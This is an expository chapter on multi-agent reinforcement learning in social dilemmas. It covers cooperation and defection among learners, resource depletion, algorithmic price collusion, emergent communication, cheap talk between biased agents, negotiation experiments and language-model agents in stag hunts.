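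Suppose both players start by cooperating with probability 0.5 (p = q = 0.5), which gives each an expected payoff of 1.5. If both lower that probability by 0.01, each gains 0.01 from its own change and loses 0.02 from the other's, so each now expects 1.49. After 50 such steps, both always defect and get 1.

Neither player has made a mistake here, so more data or a more accurate gradient would only make a selfish learner defect more reliably. A better learning method could help in the climbing game, where the agents avoided the best action because they had misjudged it.

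If each player gives weight w to the other's payoff, the gradient becomes −1 + 2w, which is positive when w is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the payoff table. The gradient also shows that the outcome changes abruptly there. At w = 0.49 the players still learn to always defect, though fifty times more slowly than at w = 0, while at w = 0.51 they learn to always cooperate.

The weight an agent must place on others' payoffs before its gradient favors contributing depends on how many others benefit. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game in which five agents each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally. A contributor gets back only 3/5 of its unit, so its own gradient is −0.4, while the group gains 2. If it also places weight w on the payoff of each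 of the other four agents, the gradient becomes −0.4 + 2.4w, which is positive once w exceeds 1/6.

These calculations hold the other agents' policies fixed, as an independent learner does. An agent that accounted for how its behaviour changes what the others learn might get more reward by cooperating, which is the idea behind opponent shaping.

### Risk instead of temptation

In the stag hunt, selfish learners can fail even when neither is tempted to exploit the other. If p and q are now the probabilities of hunting, the first player's expected payoff is 1 + p(4q − 3), with gradient 4q − 3, so the sign of the gradient depends on how likely the partner is to hunt. Two learners that both start at 0.5 have an initial gradient of −1 and learn to forage, whereas two that start at 0.8 have an initial gradient of +0.2 and learn to hunt.

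A shared reward lowers the threshold for hunting to 3/8, so the pair that starts at 0.5 would hunt, but a pair that starts at 0.3 would not.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator brings a higher reward than cooperating with it, and fear is present when defecting against a defector brings a higher reward than cooperating with it. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the stag hunt has only fear. Evidence that the partner will cooperate can remove the fear, but an agent in the prisoner's dilemma still gets a higher reward by defecting.

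### Learning in the repeated game

Two players who meet repeatedly can deter defection by punishing it in later rounds. In the game above, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 in that round. If its partner responds by defecting forever, the player loses 1 in every later round, a total discounted loss of γ/(1 − γ) at discount factor γ. This loss is at least as large as the gain when γ is at least 1/2, so cooperation can then be a Nash equilibrium if the players can remember earlier rounds.

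Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether Q-learners would find such cooperation. All the learners that played against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, learned to play optimally. All those that played against another Q-learner had difficulty, because both players kept changing their policies and neither started with one that encouraged cooperation.

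Sandholm and Crites varied how many past rounds the learners could see, whether they stored values in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. Longer histories, tables and longer exploration worked best. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that learners with no memory of past rounds always ended up defecting.

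The success against tit-for-tat shows that the algorithm could learn to respond to an opponent that rewards cooperation. Learning to cooperate is harder when both agents are beginners, because neither has a reason to cooperate until the other punishes defection, and neither has learned to punish yet.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperating is a single move in a payoff table, but elsewhere an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to do so. Leibo and colleagues studied this in two video-game-like worlds. Their agents learned independently, using deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table of values.

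In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. A picked apple grows back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player that takes two hits is out of the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so a player's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps under different conditions and counted how often they fired. The agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. When apples were most abundant, one player could not pick them as fast as they grew, so it had nothing to gain from removing the other.

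To find out what kind of game this was, the researchers took peaceful policies from the abundant settings and aggressive ones from the scarce settings, matched them against each other, and put the average scores in two-by-two tables. Most of the tables that met the definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one got no time alone with them.

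In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was higher or the radius was wider. Some versions of Wolfpack also yielded a prisoner's dilemma, so one could not always tell the two worlds apart from their payoff tables alone.

Yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting in a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. This qualifies the conclusion from the gradient, because extra capacity helps an agent learn whatever profitable behaviour was too difficult for it before, and that is not always defection.

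More patient agents, which gave more weight to future rewards, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a reward only later, when the agent can collect apples unopposed. Patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a partner may retaliate, but it can also make an agent willing to fight now for a later reward.

### Using up a shared resource

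Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, extended the problem to twelve agents and a resource they could destroy. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of producing an apple if there are at least five apples within two squares, a 1 per cent chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets 1 point, and the patch stays bare for the rest of the episode.

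A single agent learned to harvest without exhausting the apples, so the task was not too hard for the algorithm. With twelve agents, training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked what they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding and picking apples, and stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they were moving at random.

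All twelve agents were worse off even though each had become more skilled. If one agent had held back, the other eleven would have picked the apples anyway.

From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level. This happened because the agents learned to fire a beam more often that removed another agent for 25 steps, not because they learned restraint. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode.

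The recovery also had drawbacks. In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It drove the other agents out of part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while they generally exhausted the rest. When all twelve could fire and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. If one region was also richer than the others, no other agent caught up.

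By late in training, firing had itself become a social dilemma. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that fired with policies that did not, and found that an agent got more reward by firing, no matter how many others fired. The only equilibrium was for everyone to fire, yet the average reward was highest when seven agents did not.

Plain independent learners still have these problems. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes mutual defection as a common result when such agents adapt separately. Tang and colleagues tested independent learners in the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 point for any coin and its partner loses 2 if the coin was in the partner's colour. Taking the partner's coin therefore brings the same gain to the taker and the same harm to the partner as defecting in the prisoner's dilemma above. If both colours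 are equally common and the agents take coins regardless of colour, their combined score averages zero. The independent learners kept taking each other's coins because they never learned to use the action they had for punishing their partner effectively.

One remedy is to change the rewards. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) found that mixing individual and collective incentives made the resource collapse less often in a small two-agent commons game.

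### Pricing algorithms that cooperate unprompted

Selfish learners sometimes cooperate even when nobody has changed their rewards. The best-known case is pricing, where cooperation among competing firms means keeping prices high. Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners in a standard model of competing producers learned to cooperate, though usually not fully.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learners in a simulated market often learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, according to the summary in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026). This looks like punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

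Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) write in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* that such collusion is probably legal under current competition law.

Economists disagree about whether the algorithms hold prices up by threatening to punish each other. One reason for doubt is that learners can cooperate without being able to punish. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) simulated Q-learners that had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not retaliate for a partner's past moves. When the gains from cooperation were large, the agents still cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles.

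The explanation lies in what each agent observes. Suppose two learners happen to switch between cooperating and defecting at about the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each then gets 2 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so cooperating looks better. An agent would learn otherwise only by defecting while the other cooperates, when it gets 3.

The timing of updates therefore matters. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it took. Kasberger and colleagues describe work by Asker and colleagues on learners that also update the actions they did not take, using what those actions would have earned. In a simple pricing game, these learners quickly reached the competitive price, while ordinary Q-learners kept prices above it. When an agent updates its values for both cooperating and defecting against the same move by its partner, it always finds that defecting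 earns a higher reward.

How agents explore also matters. Waltman and Kaymak analysed memoryless learners that value each action by the payoff it last gave and almost never explore. A single defection is enough to end mutual cooperation, but these learners escape mutual defection only if both try cooperating in the same round, since a lone cooperator gets the worst payoff and goes back to defecting.

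If the agents explore at a fixed small rate, a rule known as ε-greedy, two simultaneous experiments are far rarer than one, so the agents nearly always defect. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent is less likely to try an action the worse it looks. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The agents then end up cooperating if

R − P > 2(P − S)

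The left side is how much worse defecting looks to a cooperating agent. The right side is how much worse cooperating looks to a defecting agent, doubled because two agents must try cooperating together. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the agents defect.

Waltman and Kaymak also ran simulations of 500,000 rounds in which exploration gradually decreased. The table shows how many of 50 runs ended in mutual cooperation when R = 9, P = 1, S = 0 and a lone defector got 10.

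| Learning rate | Boltzmann | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 0 |

With R = 6 and P = 3, no run ended in cooperation under either rule. In the first game, the same two players with the same payoffs can end up always cooperating or always defecting, depending on a setting unrelated to their interests.

### Reciprocity or an artefact?

Calvano and colleagues' learners did have a memory, so they could punish. But Meylahn and Schäfer describe a further objection, from Abada and Lambin, that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of exploration declining to zero. Once agents stop exploring, they no longer test whether another policy would earn more, so a pattern they fell into by chance can become permanent.

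Earlier results gave this objection some support. Bertrand and colleagues, in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), studied a Q-learner that played both sides of the game and remembered the previous round. It learned to cooperate more often when it explored little and updated its values slowly, and it never learned to cooperate when it made a random move 20 per cent of the time. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), two separate learners fell into long spells of defection. More experimentation helped them escape but also shortened the cooperation that followed.

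Meylahn and Schäfer tested the objection by keeping exploration constant. Their two Q-learners remember only the previous round and never settle permanently on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer ask what share of the time the learners cooperate. Three strategies can produce an equilibrium when both players use the same one. The first is to always defect. The second, grim trigger, is to cooperate only after a round in which both players cooperated. The third, win-stay, lose-shift, is to cooperate after any round in which both made the same move.

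Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a lone defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. Whether this deters defection depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, so with any discounting it gains overall. If mutual cooperation gives 48, mutual defection 25 and lone defection 50, the defector gains 2 and then loses 23.

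Meylahn and Schäfer found that agents can use cooperative strategies most of the time even if they never stop exploring. Their explanation resembles Waltman and Kaymak's. Agents stay longest with a strategy when its actions look much better than the alternatives, because random experiments are then unlikely to reverse the ranking. A formula based on how much better those actions look predicted well, across a wide range of settings, whether cooperation would dominate. Cooperation therefore does not require exploration to fade, at least in this simple game.

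Kasberger and colleagues studied which strategies the learners adopt when exploration does fade. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for defection, 12 for cooperating alone, and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. Combining these three values with four discount factors gave twelve games. They ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each game, using learning settings from Calvano and colleagues, and compared the results with laboratory experiments in which people played the same games.

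People cooperated more on average than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With a payoff of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent, although cooperation could be an equilibrium. The algorithms did not cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time in any game. When Kasberger and colleagues made them explore about fifty times as much, they cooperated slightly more than people in the two games most favourable to cooperation, but still much less in most of the others.

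People who cooperated mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The algorithms often used either win-stay, lose-shift or a previously undocumented strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using this new strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It was the most common strategy when the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.9.

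This strategy is hard to describe as reciprocity. It responds to mutual cooperation by defecting, and an opponent that always defects can exploit it in every second round, getting 50 and leaving it with 12. Its frequency suggests that much of the cooperation in experiments like Calvano and colleagues' is an artefact of the learning process and would break down against a capable opponent. Win-stay, lose-shift does punish defection, so this explanation does not account for all of the cooperation.

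The strategies that algorithms learn also depend on whether they keep the same training partner. In the main experiments, each algorithm trained with a single partner. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within larger groups, the alternating strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the most common way to cooperate. The algorithms still cooperated less than people did.

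## When do agents learn to communicate, and when can their messages be believed?

The two rescuers with private signals about the victim's door could not talk to each other, and with a penalty of −20 for splitting up, they averaged 0 at best. If one of them could send a single bit, meaning left or right, and both then entered that door, they would never split up and would choose the correct door 80 per cent of the time. Their average would be 6.0, the most that a controller that saw both signals could achieve.

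A team has good reason to communicate, but its members must first learn what their messages mean. Self-interested agents have a further problem, because a sender may do better if the receiver is misinformed.

### Learning a code from scratch

Researchers usually study learned codes in a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In the version that *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes, a sender sees an object and sends a message made of symbols with no preset meaning. A receiver sees the message and several candidate objects, and picks one of the objects. Both agents get a reward if the receiver picks the object the sender saw.

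With two equally likely objects and two symbols, the sender has four possible rules for choosing a symbol, and the receiver has four for choosing an object. Two of the sixteen combinations always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. The two successful combinations are equally good, so the agents must settle on the same one.

The game also has a babbling equilibrium in which, as Garrido-Merchán describes it, the agents ignore the channel. The receiver gains nothing by attending to symbols that are unrelated to the object, and the sender gains nothing by choosing symbols carefully when the receiver ignores them.

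Agents that start with meaningless symbols babble at first. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) explains that babbling is hard to stop because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the sender learns not to send it again. The paper compares two ways of training a team of deep Q-learners to communicate.

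Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) works by trial and error. Each agent treats sending a message as one more action and applies ordinary Q-learning to it.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) passes gradients through the channel. During training, the sender's message is a number m that goes straight into the receiver's neural network. The receiver predicts the reward for its action, and the training algorithm compares this prediction with the result. It then calculates how a slightly different message would have reduced the receiver's squared prediction error, L, and adjusts the sender's network weights θ accordingly:

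change in θ ∝ −(∂L/∂m) · (∂m/∂θ)

Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel during training. This pushed the messages towards two well-separated values, so the agents lost little information when they rounded each message to 0 or 1 after training.

A small example shows why the gradient helps. The sender sees a coin, and the receiver must name the side that is up. The team gets 1 if the receiver is right and −1 if it is wrong. As long as the receiver ignores the message, both messages earn 0 on average, whichever side is up, so the sender cannot learn by trial and error which one to send. The gradient depends on what the receiver guessed and whether it was right. Its corrections do not cancel out, because the message already slightly affects the receiver's untrained network.

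In one of Foerster and colleagues' tests, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch, and they win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been in the room. With three agents, both methods found the best policy within about 5,000 episodes. With four, trial and error beat having no messages only when all the agents used copies of the same network, and DIAL with a shared network did best.

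The difference was larger in a game where two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. Each could send one bit per step, and four of those bits arrived in time to be useful. RIAL failed to learn the task, while DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the ten digits.

DIAL makes sense only if the agents share an objective, because it adjusts the sender to reduce the receiver's error, and the receiver's reward defines that error. In a team, whatever increases the receiver's reward also benefits the sender. But if the tyre maker and its subcontractor trained their schedulers this way, the subcontractor's scheduler would learn to send the messages most useful to the tyre maker, even if they cost the subcontractor money.

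A selfish sender could instead use the receiver's gradients to find the message that would get the receiver to do what the sender wants. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) considers this an unfair advantage. Either way, one agent needs access to the other's internal workings. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that such a channel effectively turns the two agents into a single large network.

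The codes that teams learn don't have to resemble human language. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that saw photographs of about 500 kinds of object and learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment in 2018, the trained agents communicated nearly as well about patches of random noise as about the photographs. Their symbols evidently referred to some simple visual difference between the two images, rather than meaning "dog" or "car". In another experiment, agents used the longest messages for the most common inputs, the opposite of what people do, because long messages were easier to tell apart and carried no penalty.

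### What a biased sender can convey

When the sender's and receiver's interests differ, the receiver must consider why the sender chose its message. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes three cases. In cheap talk, the message has no direct effect on payoffs and commits nobody to anything. A costly signal reduces the sender's payoff, which can make it credible. In persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Most experiments with learning agents use cheap talk. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982.

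Suppose the subcontractor knows how long a job will take, a number x that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message, and the tyre maker chooses a planned delivery time y. The tyre maker wants the plan to match the facts, while the subcontractor would like a little slack, b:

tyre maker's payoff = −(y − x)²

subcontractor's payoff = −(y − x − b)²

If 1 stands for 20 working days, a bias of b = 1/20 is one day of slack.

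Full honesty isn't stable. If the tyre maker believed every report, a subcontractor that needed 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the plan it wanted. The tyre maker would then do better by subtracting 0.05 from every report, after which the subcontractor would do better by adding more than 0.05.

Vague messages can be stable, because the subcontractor can then exaggerate only by claiming a much higher category. In equilibrium, the subcontractor reveals only which of several intervals x lies in, and the tyre maker plans for the middle of that interval. If x is on the boundary between two intervals, the subcontractor must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred plan x + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

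With N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest has length

(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

This length must be positive. For b = 1/20, the lowest interval has a length of 0.4/3, or about 0.13, if there are three intervals, but −0.05 if there are four, so the subcontractor can send at most three messages with different meanings. The cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47, so the messages mean roughly "under three days", "three to nine days" and "more than nine days".

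The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias. The last column shows how much the message reduces the tyre maker's average squared error.

| Bias b | Number of intervals | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0% |

In Crawford and Sobel's model, messages become gradually less informative as interests diverge, and they convey nothing only once the bias reaches a quarter of the range. Some machine-learning papers overstate this result. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) cites Crawford and Sobel for the claim that once interests diverge by a finite amount, "no communication is to be expected". In the model, this is true of large differences but not of small ones. However, babbling, in which messages carry no information, is an equilibrium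 at every level of bias, so agents that could communicate may still fail to.

The model also assumes that both sides have already reached an equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the sender with a Q-learner that adjusts its messages by trial and error. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it.

When interests coincided, the sender learned to communicate even if its messages were meaningless at first. In the main setting, any stable outcome gave at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit. Exploration can prevent the agents from getting the rest. Since an exploring sender might have chosen any message at random, the receiver responds cautiously, and the sender then gains by exaggerating to offset that caution.

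Calvano and colleagues proved that when the sender is biased, no policy is stable, including the equilibria with intervals. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below it, the messages revealed the state almost exactly, but their meanings kept shifting as the sender exaggerated and the receiver adjusted. Both agents did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This depends on the receiver adjusting quickly enough, since a slower one would spend part of each cycle believing exaggerated messages.

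### Dividing peppers, cherries and strawberries

Cao and colleagues tested communication between self-interested agents in a negotiation game. Two agents divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent has its own value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10, and cannot see the other's values. The agents take turns proposing how many of each item they would keep. Either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal and taking whatever is left. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

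The number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit, the agent that made the last offer could demand almost everything.

In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. These were worth 8, 7 and 1 points each to agent A, and 8, 3 and 2 to agent B. B's last proposal was to keep four peppers and one cherry, which would give B 35 points and A 37. The agents' joint efficiency, which is their total payoff divided by the best possible total, would then be 72 out of 77, or 94 per cent.

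The agents had one, both or neither of two communication channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposals. The symbol channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding and which the other agent could not check. Without the proposal channel, the agents still made proposals that determined the division, but each had to accept or refuse the other's proposal without seeing it.

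Selfish agents learned from their own payoff, while prosocial agents learned from the sum of both agents' payoffs, so two prosocial agents paired together had the same objective. The table gives average joint efficiency over 20 training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 128 games.

| Channel | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
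| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With proposals alone, prosocial pairs reached 0.93. The middle half of the results for selfish pairs ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, the same range as with both channels.

Cao and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. For selfish pairs, the classifiers were right 21 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol. For prosocial pairs, the classifiers guessed agent B's values correctly 81 per cent of the time, but agent A's only 26 per cent. In these pairs, B described its values and A used them to make a good proposal.

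Cao and colleagues took the results to suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. There is good evidence that the teams learned a useful code, although the gain in joint efficiency from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small. The game leaves little room for improvement because a team can do well without communicating. An item is worth 5 points on average to one agent, and 6.8 to whichever of the two values it more. If a prosocial agent keeps every item it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest to its partner, the pair's joint efficiency is already about 0.93.

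The evidence about selfish agents is weaker. If one agent takes everything, joint efficiency averages about 0.73, close to what selfish pairs achieved whether or not they could exchange symbols. Cao and colleagues did observe these agents randomly alternating in taking all the items. But when proposals are hidden, a selfish agent does best to claim every item it values, whatever it has said, because the accepting agent cannot see the proposal. No message could change the outcome, so even perfectly rational selfish agents would have no reason to communicate.

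The success with proposals also does not show that selfish agents can learn to talk. A proposal is an offer that binds its sender, so making one is an action in the game. Proposals also have a fixed meaning from the start and let the other agent see what it is accepting. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three advantages over symbols.

The agents also had no memory of earlier games, which Cao and colleagues suspected was part of the explanation. They suggested that in repeated play, an agent could punish a partner whose messages did not match its proposals.

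### One agent in a mixed community

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten partners. Either one or five of the partners were prosocial, and the rest were selfish. In some runs, the agent could tell which partner it was facing. The researchers then tested the agent with only the prosocial partners.

Selfish agents exploited prosocial ones more effectively when they could identify their partners. With one prosocial partner in the community and only the proposal channel open, a selfish agent that moved first got 81 per cent of its best possible payoff when partners were anonymous, and 96 per cent when it could identify them. With five prosocial partners, identification raised this figure from 82 to 100 per cent. The agents' internal representations of their partners clustered by whether the partner was selfish or prosocial, though nobody had given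 them this information.

Being able to identify their partners had mixed effects on prosocial agents. The symbols carried information only when a prosocial agent moved first in a community with five prosocial partners and could not identify them. Joint efficiency in that setting was 0.98. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents that could recognise prosocial partners relied on this ability and ignored the symbols.

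Even there, no common language emerged. The five prosocial partners all talked to the same agent, but they used the symbols in largely unrelated ways.

### Partial conflict

*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that most research on learned codes concerns teams and that few experiments involve fully competitive agents. In some experiments, teams compete with each other. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that this competition improved the language used within each team, whose members still shared a goal.

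*Emergent Communication under Competition* instead varied how much the sender's and receiver's interests conflicted. Agents that used standard learning algorithms communicated when their interests partly conflicted, but they conveyed less as the conflict grew. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts this gradual decline. The results contradict the idea that only fully cooperative agents can learn to communicate.

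The paper also returned to the negotiation game and could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' results with symbols, but selfish agents did learn to communicate after a change to the rule for ending the game. Communication emerged only when both agents benefited from it. Selfish agents therefore seem to have failed to communicate in the original game largely because of its rules.

The paper distinguishes communication from manipulation because a message can affect a receiver without benefiting it. For example, a sender might learn to move the receiver towards the sender's preferred action when the receiver would have done better by ignoring the message. An experimenter who measured only the message's effect would count this as successful communication.

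### Checking whether messages matter

Agents can also appear to communicate when their messages have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what another agent does. The paper found that most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

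Researchers trained pairs of agents with different but partly compatible interests on payoff tables that changed at random every round. Both agents saw both players' payoffs and exchanged messages before acting. Speaker consistency, a common measure, captures how much an agent's message reveals about its next action. In games where each agent had two actions, it was 0.202, well above the level for random messages, and one agent seemed to be announcing its plans.

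Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although no agent could have been using the messages. It was 0.171 even when the part of the network that produced messages received no training, but fell to 0.028 when separate networks produced the messages and the actions.

This happened because a single network produced both the message and the action. As the network learned to choose actions, it also learned to separate situations that called for different ones. Even an untrained message layer on top of such a network tends to produce different messages for different actions. The other agent also gained no new information from the messages, since it could predict the speaker's action equally well from the payoffs.

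Lowe and colleagues recommend changing a message and measuring how the listener's behaviour changes, which they call the causal influence of communication. In their games, changing the message had almost no effect on the listener 89 per cent of the time when each agent had two actions, and 99.9 per cent of the time when each had eight.

By this standard, the classifiers that Cao and colleagues trained detect only signalling. The higher joint efficiency of prosocial pairs with symbols is better evidence that they also listened. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues trained agents with a bias towards both signalling and listening, and found that this made it easier for the agents to learn to communicate.

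### Rewarding agents for being heeded

Researchers can also reward an agent during training for influencing its listener. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained self-interested agents on two social dilemmas. In Harvest, the agents can overexploit a shared supply of apples, and in Cleanup, someone has to clean a river for apples to grow. Each agent sent one symbol per step to all the others.

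For choosing messages, agent k learned from the reward αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward and c measures its influence on the other agents. For one listener, c compares the probabilities of the listener's actions after the actual message, p(a | m), with the average over the messages that k might have sent, p(a):

c = Σₐ p(a | m) · log( p(a | m) / p(a) )

Suppose a listener goes to the river with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after the other, and the sender uses both equally often. The listener's average probability of going is 0.5, and the sender earns an influence reward of about 0.37 (using natural logarithms) for each symbol it sends. If the listener ignores the symbols, the sender earns 0.

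Jaques and colleagues argue that the listener is protected from manipulation because it learns which actions to take from its ordinary reward alone. It learns to respond to messages only if that helps it collect more apples. To influence the listener, a sender must therefore provide useful information.

The results mostly support this. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples in total than agents whose messages were trained only on ordinary reward. Across 100 training runs in each game, the agents most influenced by others' messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Listeners responded selectively, with an agent's influence rising above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps.

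Agents that learned better in general might both respond to more messages and collect more apples, which could also explain the correlation. Jaques and colleagues also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would have lost its influence. If the agents had met only once, nothing would have prevented a sender from lying.

The senders also differed from ordinary self-interested agents. In Cleanup, the best results came with α = 0, which means that the part of the agent that chose messages received no reward for apples and so had nothing to gain from sending a rival to the wrong place. The experiment therefore shows that a different reward can produce useful messages between agents that otherwise act selfishly, but not that such agents would communicate honestly if they also chose their messages selfishly.

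### Agents that already share a language

Language models learn from human text, so they do not have to invent a code. When one model sends another the word "stag", both already interpret it the same way, but the receiver still has to predict whether the sender will do what it announced.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this by having four open-weight models from 2024 play a stag hunt together. Each got 10 points if all four hunted stag. An agent that hunted hare always got 3, and an agent that hunted stag got nothing if anyone else hunted hare. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own score.

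Without communication, the models never cooperated. When each could broadcast one word before acting, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. In groups of two pairs from the same model family, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

The payoffs help to explain why one word was enough. Hunting stag is the better choice if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the other three will all hunt it too. An agent that plans to hunt stag therefore benefits if the others know. An agent that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them into hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains when the other player cooperates, so even an agent that plans to defect has a reason to promise cooperation. A stag hunt can also give agents a reason to mislead if the payoff from foraging is higher when the partner hunts, which Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition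 allows.

Madmoun and Lahlou found that communication helped less reliably in a public goods game in which four agents could pay to punish each other. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but reduced the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. They say that agents that announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

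When the multiplier was 4, messages helped agents coordinate, raising contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.0. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributor's whole contribution, so agents had no reason to cheat. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor gets back only 40 per cent, which gave agents a reason to cheat, and messages lowered their payoffs.

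El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied false messages in the same stag hunt by making one of the four agents always say "stag" and hunt hare. The liar gained nothing by lying, since it would have got 3 anyway, but it made a successful stag hunt impossible. The other agents chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second, and still 38 per cent in the fifth, after four broken promises.

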